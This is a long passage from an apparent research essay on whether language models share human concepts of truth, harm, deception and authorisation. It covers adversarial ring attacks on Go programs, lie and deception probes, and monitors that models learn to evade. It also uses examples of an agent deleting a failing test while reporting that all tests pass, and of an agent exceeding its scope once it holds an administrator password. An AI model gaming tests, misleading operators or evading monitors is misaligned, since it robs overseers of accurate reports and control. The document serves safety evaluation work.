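KataGo has a new concept by the suggested test, because it evaluates two positions differently even though they are the same in every way that matters to a human player. This distinction is a mistake, which can be checked under the rules of Go because the opponent really can capture the group. If a system and an assessor disagreed about whether a case was deception, there would be no equivalent check to show which was right. The error also wasn't apparent from KataGo's general strength. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used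 it for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited the flaw.

Search can make up for some of the network's misjudgement, because it may look far enough ahead to find the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With about 300 times as much search, it chose a winning move in eight of them. However, in five positions from games against a KataGo that already searched much more deeply, it chose a losing move even with a billion steps of search.

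Other Go programs have the same weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy and used it to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people have used it against several more. KataGo and these programs were built on convolutional networks, which process the board through small overlapping patches. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ruled out this design as the cause by training a strong transformer-based Go program, which also lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against opponents like itself may have little reason to explore such positions.

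This result complicates the argument from convergence. Different Go systems seem to have learned similar concepts of a living group, as premise 1 predicts, but their concepts differ from the human one in the same unusual cases. Checking one of these programs against another would therefore have been a poor way to discover the mistake.

Attempts to teach KataGo about rings have had only partial success. In December 2022, its official training run began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of games. The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker, but modified attackers beat them. One of these won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play.

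Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. The final version defeated all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one still won 81% of its games against it at a moderate search setting. Training this new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

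The successful attackers in these nine rounds, and the new one, all relied on rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside. People find the variations subtle and about equally easy to handle, but the retrained program treated them as separate problems. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these systems "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. However, the channels that reacted to closed rings suggest that the original KataGo, at least, does represent something about rings but incorrectly predicts from it whether the group will survive.

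## Whether the concepts in safety claims are shared

Premise 3 is that the concepts models share with people include those in safety claims. Most of the evidence so far concerns photographs, everyday nouns and board games, and even the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues fitted to four language models covers features in general. Researchers have tested truth, harm and deception more directly, usually by looking for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the concept. If the concept is shared, the direction should recur in other models and languages, and it should still identify the concept in kinds of cases that were not used to find it.

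### Probes and steering directions

To find a direction for truth, researchers run statements labelled true or false through a model and record the activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token. The mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. A probe is a direction $w$ whose score, $w^\top h$, should be higher for true statements. Researchers usually report its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement higher than every true one has an AUROC of 0.

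Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model processes a text, researchers replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,w,$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the push, and see whether the output changes.

The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, and true statements exceed false ones on average by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A good probe weights each number by its difference divided by its variance. The weights are 0.5 and 1, so the probe relies more on the second number, which is less noisy. But true and false statements differ more on the first number, so pushing the activations along the probe's direction moves them to where true statements rarely are.

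Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They tried a range of directions between the noise-adjusted probe and the plain mean difference, and compared their steering effects after setting the strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing.

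If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that information, and it may not be the concept the label names. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of a statement. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on Spanish–English translations, which have almost no words in common with the training statements. The wording classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97.

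The same probes did much worse when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. Judging by wording alone scored 0.00, because any pair of numbers that makes one statement true makes the other false. The probe scored 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something close to "the first number is bigger".

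*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for lies, trained on facts from one of three subjects (geography, science and history), scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise a fiction game rather than lies, because every lie in the data followed a prompt that proposed such a game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question.

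### Truth and lying

Truth probes transfer fairly well between models. Sadeghi and Becker ran neutral text through pairs of models and fitted a linear map between their activations, without using any statements labelled true or false. They then used the map to transfer probes from one model to the other. Transferred probes for truthfulness and review sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if the receiving model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would have an AUROC of 0.84.

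Steering directions lost more of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers set beforehand. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that steering transfers unevenly even within a model family. Vectors that make a model answer in a particular language worked almost fully in a larger Gemma model for some languages and hardly at all for others.

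So models from different companies seem to encode the truth of ordinary statements in corresponding ways, but the same can't be assumed of harder statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models on nine tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest task used statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the main model, probes from layers 4 to 10 judged such statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. They had probably learned whether the city and the country go together, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

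Even these probes generalized poorly on counting. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on that task scored 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Results on arithmetic were mixed. A probe trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on facts about cities, which suggests a fairly general direction for truth, but probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

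Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could do these calculations. If a model can't work out whether an equation holds, a probe can't find the answer in its activations, and the probe's failure would reflect the model's lack of skill rather than a missing concept. Lack of skill is a less plausible explanation for the counting result, because a different probe could read the information. The truth direction also changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a statement about a city was correct, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. An assessor who calibrated a probe on one type of prompt might therefore read the wrong direction on another.

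Larger models may do better with negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found strong generalisation across simple logical changes but weaker results on general-knowledge questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes often failed to transfer between tasks in three models. Its probes predicted whether the model's own answer was right, and a model's tendency to err on one task may have little to do with its tendency to err on another.

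A lie also requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, so a lie detector has to distinguish lies from mistakes. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, six times each, and then steered them along a direction towards "unknown". The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. The direction follows a model's uncertainty more than its accuracy. A confidently wrong model would look honest, and people also call a speaker honest who is sincerely mistaken.

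In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the toughest test of lie detection so far. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other figures. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says as an assistant. In the raw data, the character's prompt reveals which answers are lies, so they also placed both answers after the same prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to separate true answers from false ones.

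To find out what the probes had learned instead, the researchers built three sets of examples in which truth and a likely substitute for it would give opposite labels.

| Possible substitute for truth | How the test separates the two |
|---|---|
| The answer that the model is likelier to write | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the likelier one |
| What the current character believes | The model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
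| Whether the answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between (13) and [11] |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that break an instruction, passed all three and did best on the characters. This suggests that the models did encode truth and that the earlier probes failed because their training examples were poor. The new probe's success on the brackets test is less surprising than its success elsewhere, because its training data resembled that test.

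People wouldn't normally say that an actor is lying when she delivers a false line. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their stricter definition because a user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. That definition is sensible for a filter, but a probe that ignores role-play might be closer to the human concept of lying than one that flags it. This doesn't excuse a probe that fails the brackets test, because people don't think punctuation makes 7 + 6 = 11 honest.

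### Harmfulness and refusal

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can find a direction for refusal by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated such requests from English into 13 other languages. In models from several families, directions found in one language also controlled refusal in the others. However, they computed a separate direction for each model, so the result shows that the same method works in every family, but not whether one model's direction would work in another. The closest evidence for that comes from *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which reports that a vector for reducing toxic text could be transferred between GPT-2 models.

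The agreement across languages also varies in degree. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one Qwen model, and measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Strengthening the English refusal direction made the model refuse nearly all harmful requests in Belarusian, but only a little over half in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

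The model's concept of harm may not extend to certain languages, or the model may not have understood the requests in them. The study doesn't separate these explanations, because it counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, and a model that understands little Bashkir might give a confused answer instead of refusing. Either way, an assessor who tested the word "harmful" only in English would get too favourable a picture.

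A refusal direction may not represent harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. In three models, the activations grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful at the first position, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. The two directions were close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

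Pushing a model along either direction can make it refuse, so the researchers needed a task that distinguishes the two. After a harmless request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing along a direction that encodes harm should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along one that encodes refusal should leave it at "No", which sounds like a refusal. The harmfulness direction switched the answer and the refusal direction generally didn't. This is better evidence than a probe score alone, because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm as well as whether it refuses.

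The separation between harmfulness and refusal explains some familiar errors. A model may refuse to say how to "kill the lights" in a room even though its activations fall among those for harmless requests. It may also accept a request when its activations fall among those for harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the position of the activations could be used to detect harmful requests that the models had accepted. This method detected 93.9% of them in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2.

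These figures matter for premise 3 because a model that lacks a human concept can behave the same as one that has it but doesn't act on it. Llama 2 mostly had the information but didn't act on it. In the other two models, over 40% of the accepted requests also looked harmless in the models' internal representations. Unless the detector's cut-off was badly placed, those models grouped these requests differently from the people who compiled the lists. A monitor reading this direction could catch the first kind of failure but not the second.

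"Harmful" may also cover several concepts. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than the refusal directions did. This fits the earlier point that harm depends partly on values, and it means a probe trained on requests about weapons may miss one that would harm somebody's privacy.

### Deception

Deception is harder to test than lying because true statements can also deceive. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag the true but misleading report from the software agent that deleted a failing test.

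Probes trained on deception itself vary widely in performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 of them and finds that the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) explained 70.6% of this variation, more than the training data or the layer. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the most suitable probe for each type of deception raised the gain to 0.108, but that figure depends on choosing after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that an organisation could get much of the gain in advance if it knows which type of deception it is looking for. A model may therefore have several deception-related concepts and no single one that covers everything people call deception.

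Labelling examples of deception is a more basic problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape. A dog that whines at the door may make its owner believe it needs the toilet, when it has only learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs in order to influence what an opponent believes. Assessors worry most about this last kind, which Smith and colleagues call strategic, but they often can't distinguish it from a learned habit using a single transcript.

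One case is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model is told about the monitor and see whether the summaries change.

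Role-play causes more trouble, because a model told to play a deceiver may be following instructions without trying to make anyone believe anything. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Researchers could label falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, or use the model's written reasoning to identify intent. Smith and colleagues think these workarounds help but aren't enough. They accept labels from written reasoning for current models, but have doubts about whether this will last.

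Another approach is to ask models to recognise deception by others. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), language models judged arguments from a dataset that defined deception as arguing against one's own belief, whether or not the facts were right. Their performance fell to near chance, and their explanations showed that they judged honesty by factual correctness. The low scores don't prove that the models lack the concept, because the texts may contain no sign of what their writers believed. The reliance on correctness is more worrying, because it would lead a model to accept the software agent's report as honest.

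Premise 3 is best supported for the truth of simple statements and least supported for deception. Nobody can yet say how well a deception direction transfers from one model to another, because a failed transfer might reflect different concepts or only different labels.

### What further training changes

Even where a model has a human concept, later training could blur it or detach it from behaviour. Zhao and colleagues saw detachment after giving models a small amount of extra training to accept harmful requests. The models' responses changed, but their activations for new harmful requests were still grouped almost exactly as before. This training was brief and narrow, so a long course of reinforcement learning might have deeper effects.

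A newer method shows which words a model is ready to use about a situation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the activations at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

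Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the ranking reflects a general tendency to use each word, regardless of what the model is about to write in the current text.

The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that tended to write malicious code. Both models represented their behavior with words people would use for it, but this did not prevent the behavior.

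The researchers also compared a model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, reactions such as concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played another character, the lens showed that it registered its own responses as fictional. The training therefore added content that people would recognise, which is evidence against any simple claim that training erodes shared concepts.

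In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training never directly rewarded this. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement. This is unusually good evidence that a concept can play something like the same role in a model as it does in people, because the experiment links what the model would say about honesty to what it does.

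The lens has an important limitation as a test of premise 3 because it can only produce words from the model's vocabulary. Its basic form covers single tokens, so it misses many longer expressions. It would either miss a concept that has no human word or show it under the nearest available label. Finding the word "trick" in the output also doesn't establish which cases the model classifies as tricks.

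Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but training can make it less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. It received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes the drop in monitorability to the model's written reasoning, which contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The model also had more control over what it wrote there. OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and concludes that auditors need to examine more than written reasoning.

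This weakens the assessor's evidence, particularly one of the sources of deception labels that Smith and colleagues still considered sound in 2025. It doesn't show that Astra's concepts have moved away from human ones, because a model may need a good grasp of what people find incriminating to leave out what would incriminate it.

Detectors based on activations could fill part of the gap if developers don't also train against them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that a model trained with a lie detector may become honest or may learn to evade it, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches. After such training, the same detector finding no lies is no longer independent evidence that the model is honest.

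## How much agreement a safety claim needs

Premise 5 is that models and people agree closely enough for the wording of a safety claim to be meaningful and checkable. An assessor can check some claims without knowing anything about a model's concepts, but other claims are largely about those concepts. For the software agent that writes code and reports on its work, an example of the first kind is the claim that it "does not act outside its authorised scope", and an example of the second is the claim that it "does not deceive its operators".

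### Four requirements

A claim may depend on up to four things, which ask progressively more of the model:

1. Assessors can classify the outcomes themselves.
2. The human concept and the model's concept agree on the cases that come up in use.
3. The model has an internal state that researchers can find and that tracks the word.
4. That state plays the part in the model's decisions that the word implies.

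The claim about scope may only require that assessors can classify outcomes. Suppose the operators list the folders that the agent may change, and a log records every command. An assessor can compare the log with the list, regardless of how the model represents permission. Some cases need judgement. If an operator asks the agent to "clean up old files" and it deletes a backup, the list won't show whether the operator meant to allow that. But the operator can usually tell the assessor, so people can still classify the outcome.

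Deception is harder to recognise from outcomes. When an agent deletes a failing test and truthfully reports that every test passes, an assessor can ask the operators what they now believe about their software and compare this with the facts. That would be enough to check the weaker claim that the agent's reports don't leave its operators with false beliefs. But "deceive" usually implies that the agent was trying to mislead them, and a careless agent could have produced the same report and the same false belief.

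Agreement between concepts matters when the model has to classify cases itself. An agent told to "stay within scope", without a list of folders, must decide whether a shared database belongs to its project. An agent told not to deceive must decide whether to mention a test it deleted. The concepts need to agree only on cases the agent meets, so a programming agent and its operators can safely disagree about bluffing in poker. But high average agreement can hide disagreement about the rare cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

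Assessors need to find an internal state to catch what outcomes don't reveal. A monitor that reads the agent's activations has to detect when the agent is exceeding its permissions or trying to mislead, including in kinds of cases that weren't used to build the monitor. The state it reads might still have no influence on what the agent does. This is compatible with the scope claim, which is true even of an agent that stays within scope only because it lacks the other passwords. A claim about deception requires more, because the effect the agent expects to have on the operators has to help explain why it wrote what it did. To test this, researchers would have to change the state, or change what the agent knows about its readers, and see whether its reports change.

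| Requirement | Authorised scope | Deception | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors can classify outcomes | Usually met, using logs and operators' answers | Met for false beliefs but not for intent | Checks of the assessors' own accuracy |
| Concepts agree in use | Needed if the agent interprets its own scope | Needed if the agent follows an instruction not to deceive | Verdicts from people and the model on the same real cases |
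| A findable state tracks the word | Needed for monitors that read activations | Needed to catch deception that outcomes don't reveal | Probes that work on new kinds of cases |
| The state plays the right part | Needed only for claims about why the agent stays in scope | Part of what the word means | Experiments that change the state and observe decisions |

Most evidence of convergence bears only indirectly on whether models and humans would reach the same verdicts. If two systems represent the same items as neighbours but at different distances, they will probably apply a word to the same close cases but may differ on where it stops applying. Comparisons between models and people on everyday nouns are more relevant, though agreement about birds and vegetables is only weak evidence of agreement about permissions.

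Probes for the truth of simple statements can find the required state for one ingredient of deception, and they transfer fairly well between models. In other experiments, changing a harmfulness direction also changed the model's judgment of whether a request could cause harm. These results come close to showing that a state plays the right role. The case for authorisation still rests mostly on analogy with these other concepts.

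### A bound that needs no shared concept

When assessors can classify outcomes, they can limit the rate of violations with simple arithmetic. Suppose a detector checks each of the agent's actions and sometimes raises a flag. Let $V$ mean that an action is a violation and $D$ that the detector fires. Every violation is either flagged or missed, so

$$P(V)=P(V \text{ and } D)+P(V \text{ and not } D)\;\le\; P(D)+P(V \text{ and not } D).$$

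Flagged violations can't outnumber flags, so the rate of violations is at most the detector's firing rate plus the rate of violations it misses.

Suppose the detector fires on 1 action in 100,000. Someone might be tempted to present that as the rate of violations, but it leaves out the misses. To estimate those, assessors check 3,000 random actions that the detector didn't flag, and find no violation. If a share $p$ of unflagged actions were violations, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

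$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

With 95% confidence, the detector misses a violation in at most about 1 action in 1,000. That limit is a hundred times the rate at which the detector fires, so misses account for almost the whole bound. Over a million actions, the detector would raise about ten flags, and the evidence would still allow for nearly 1,000 undetected violations. If the assessors had found a single violation in their sample, the bound on misses would have risen to about 1 in 630.

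The quality of the detector hardly affects this result. Even a broken detector that never fired would give a bound of 1 in 1,000, because the bound comes from people checking the sample. They would need about 300,000 checks without finding a miss to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, and about 30 million to lower it to 1 in 10 million.

Evidence about the model's concepts could replace much of this labour. Suppose the assessors had good reason to believe the detector catches at least 90% of violations. They could then conclude, without any further checking, that violations are at most $1/0.9$ times as common as flags, or about 1 in 90,000 actions. This bound is roughly ninety times tighter than the one from sampling. But the 90% has to hold for the violations that occur in use, including kinds that nobody thought to test. An assessor who relies on this figure assumes that the detector's boundary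 stays close to the human one.

Assessors can also use the detector more modestly, to decide which actions people should check. Suppose they spend half of their 3,000 checks on the 1% of unflagged actions that the detector scores as most suspicious. If its ranking is better than chance, they are more likely to find a violation. But the other 99% of actions get 1,500 checks, so the guaranteed bound after a clean result doubles to about 1 in 500. The ranking can't tighten that bound unless the assessors also assume something about how well it works.

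The bound from sampling holds only if the sample resembles the agent's actual use. Three thousand actions from a month of routine maintenance provide little evidence about what the agent will do with an administrator's password. Assessors should also draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that it can't behave differently in the cases they will check.

The other condition is that the assessors judge correctly. If they recognise only half of the violations they look at, the bound doubles to 1 in 500, and if they recognise none, a clean sample is no evidence. For the scope claim, operators can measure the share that assessors recognise by planting known violations among the samples. Planting is less helpful for deception, because someone has to invent the examples, and the deceptions that matter most may be ones people wouldn't think of. A deceptive agent could also produce a clean sample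 by misleading the assessors as well as the operators.

### Why agreement on past cases leaves the next one open

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example that shows why a perfect record doesn't fix a concept's boundary. It uses a word he invented, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

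Whether "grue" or "green" looks artificial depends on the language one starts with. One could object that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a time $t$. Goodman answered by adding the word "bleen", for things that are examined before $t$ and blue, or otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention $t$ to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or otherwise bleen".

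An agent's concept of scope could have a similar split. The agent might count an action as permitted if the operators allowed it, until it first gets an administrator's password. After that, it might count any action that finishes the job as permitted. It would pass every check made before it got the password. Such a concept is less contrived than "grue", because training can only shape behaviour in the situations it includes. If none of those situations involved an administrator's password, training would not have favoured the human concept over the split one.

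Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning they have used it successfully in many earlier predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) compares his riddle with problems in machine learning and points out that entrenchment might only reflect an accident of history. It also suggests that green things may look alike to us because recognising them helped our ancestors survive.

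This gives some reason for optimism about language models. Human text is full of people extending "authorised" to new cases, so a model that learns from it picks up the word's entrenchment as well as the word. But long training on programming tasks builds up another track record, in which "whatever gets the program to run" may be a more successful category than "authorised". A general solution to the riddle would help, and philosophers are still proposing candidates. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) argues that a real solution must cover more than the particular case of "grue".

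In Quine's example, a linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part." *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) describes the maxim behind this choice, which is that a short word probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole. Quine thinks the maxim explains the choice but doesn't give it an objective basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* lists this "inscrutability of reference" as one of his two arguments that translation is indeterminate.

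The two translations fit the same occasions but give different counts, since one rabbit has many parts. Counting matters for a safety claim because a violation rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose an agent copies a customer database in 500 small reads, each of which the operators allow. Assessors who check individual commands will find no violation, while assessors who count the copying as one action may find a serious one. The claim needs a definition of an action before anyone samples from the log.

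The philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem, which concerns what an internal state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a mental state that is caused by dogs and sometimes, in bad light, by a fox. The state could mean "dog", in which case the fox produces an error, or it could mean "dog or fox", in which case there is no error. The first reading seems more natural, but a list of what activates the state can't show which is right, because the list is the same on both readings.

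One response is that only causes under normal conditions, such as good light, fix the meaning. But the state might then mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". Requiring normal conditions also doesn't exclude the intermediate steps, since even in good light both the dog and its image on the retina lead to the state. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this second difficulty the distality problem and argue that a theory of mental content has to solve both. No theory is generally accepted.

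An assessor could meet both problems in a probe for permission. Suppose a state in the agent becomes active when an operator approves a change, and also when somebody forges the approval. The state might represent approval, in which case the forgery has fooled the agent. It might instead represent "approval or a convincing forgery", or only the word "approved" in a message. Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by checking whether the state also becomes active for spoken approval, or for approval the operator has since withdrawn. But each set of tests is finite, so some longer and stranger disjunction will always fit the results.

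*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem, since two models could respond in the same way to approvals and forgeries. Several Go programs similarly misjudged the same closed rings. The paper draws on theories that tie what a state represents to its function, which can come from learning as well as evolution and depends partly on which other parts of the system use the state and for what. For example, if training penalised the agent for acting on forged approvals, there is a good reason to call its response to a forgery a mistake. According to the paper, researchers should therefore identify the internal state, explain how it contributes to success and failure, and trace its causal role. These steps are close to the two most demanding requirements, and no amount of agreement between representations can replace them.

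### Davidson's reply

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) argues that the idea of completely alien concepts makes no sense. If that is right, a model that seems to use our words well can't have completely alien concepts, though these puzzles might suggest that it could. To treat sounds as speech, an interpreter has to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and can't do that without translating what the speaker says. The interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and meanings together, which is possible only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things and matching sentences the speaker accepts with conditions that hold at the time. Davidson called this assumption charity, and wrote that "charity is forced on us".

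Davidson illustrated this with sailing boats. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using "yawl" for what you call a ketch than to have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. You can identify this difference only because you agree about boats, masts and nearly everything else. Davidson also noticed that people who claim to have found an alien scheme of concepts describe it in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, used English to explain a Hopi view of the world that supposedly couldn't be matched with English.

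Davidson's argument is a good reply to the claim that human and machine concepts differ everywhere. An assessor who says that a model has an unusual concept of permission must already share enough with the model to describe the difference. But the argument gives much weaker support to a safety claim, because it concerns agreement on most matters, and the safety claim may depend on only a few. Davidson accepted that a word in one language may pick out a set of things that no word in another does. The split concept of scope is a local difference of this kind, and an interpreter could read the agent charitably for years without coming across it.

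Davidson also denied that any general principle settles whether a difference lies in beliefs or in concepts. The distinction matters when fixing the problem. An agent that deletes a shared database may wrongly believe that its operator approved, or it may count silence as approval. Better information would help in the first case but not in the second. The deletion counts as a scope violation in both cases, which is another advantage of claims that assessors can check from outcomes.

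The argument's starting point is a problem for deception. An interpreter begins with sentences that the speaker holds true, but a deceptive agent asserts sentences it doesn't hold true, so its written reports are a poor basis for working out what its words mean. Asking a second model to interpret the first may not help. Davidson imagined somebody translating Plutonian into Saturnian and Saturnian into English, and observed that we would have to trust our translation of Saturnian before we could believe that any translating was going on. Similarly, an assessor who relies on a monitoring model's explanation of an agent would first have to trust their own interpretation of the monitoring model.

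### Meaning as use

Another reply, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, is that a word's meaning is its use. On this view, an agent that uses "authorised" as its operators do throughout their work has their concept, and there is no hidden extension to worry about.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, regard large language models as a practical version of this view. They think it runs into a problem that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Any finite history of use fits many rules that differ on cases that haven't come up. If a manager has only ever handled invoices below £10,000, her decisions fit both "approve every genuine invoice" and "approve every genuine invoice below £10,000". Barman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a fixed set of cases don't by themselves establish that a model has mastered a meaning.

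One proposal is to test whether a model preserves a rule when its domain grows in a principled way, focusing on abstraction and recursion. For authorisation, a recursion test might have one agent pass a task to a second, which passes it to a third. People would normally expect the third agent to have no more permission than the first. Getting this right at every depth tested would be better evidence that a model has the rule than only passing many similar cases, though the tests would still be finite.

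A defender of meaning as use can point out that use also includes correction. People don't decide in advance everything that "authorised" covers. They argue about new cases, and somebody with the right to decide settles them. An agent that asks before acting in unclear cases can take part in this practice without knowing beforehand how the word applies to every case. It needs to agree with its operators about which cases are unclear, which is a smaller demand. It can still fail if it feels sure that the shared database is in scope, because then it won't ask. And an agent that means to deceive its operators has no reason to ask them whether its report is misleading.

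### New words for model concepts

If human words fit a model's concepts imperfectly, people could invent better ones. Hewitt and colleagues recommend this in their position paper, partly to guard against wishful thinking. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, where the M stands for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Assessors could easily adopt this notation. For example, "the probe for $\text{deception}_M$ found nothing" is more accurate than "the model isn't deceptive", though less reassuring.

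The researchers also teach models new words by adding a word to the vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that encodes it. In one experiment, they created the word $\text{good}_M$ for responses that the language model Gemma itself rates as good. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request and trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not $\text{good}_M$", the model refused on safety grounds, which fitted their finding that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. The effect on scores was small, with an average of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely $\text{good}_M$" answers and 3.2 for the opposite.

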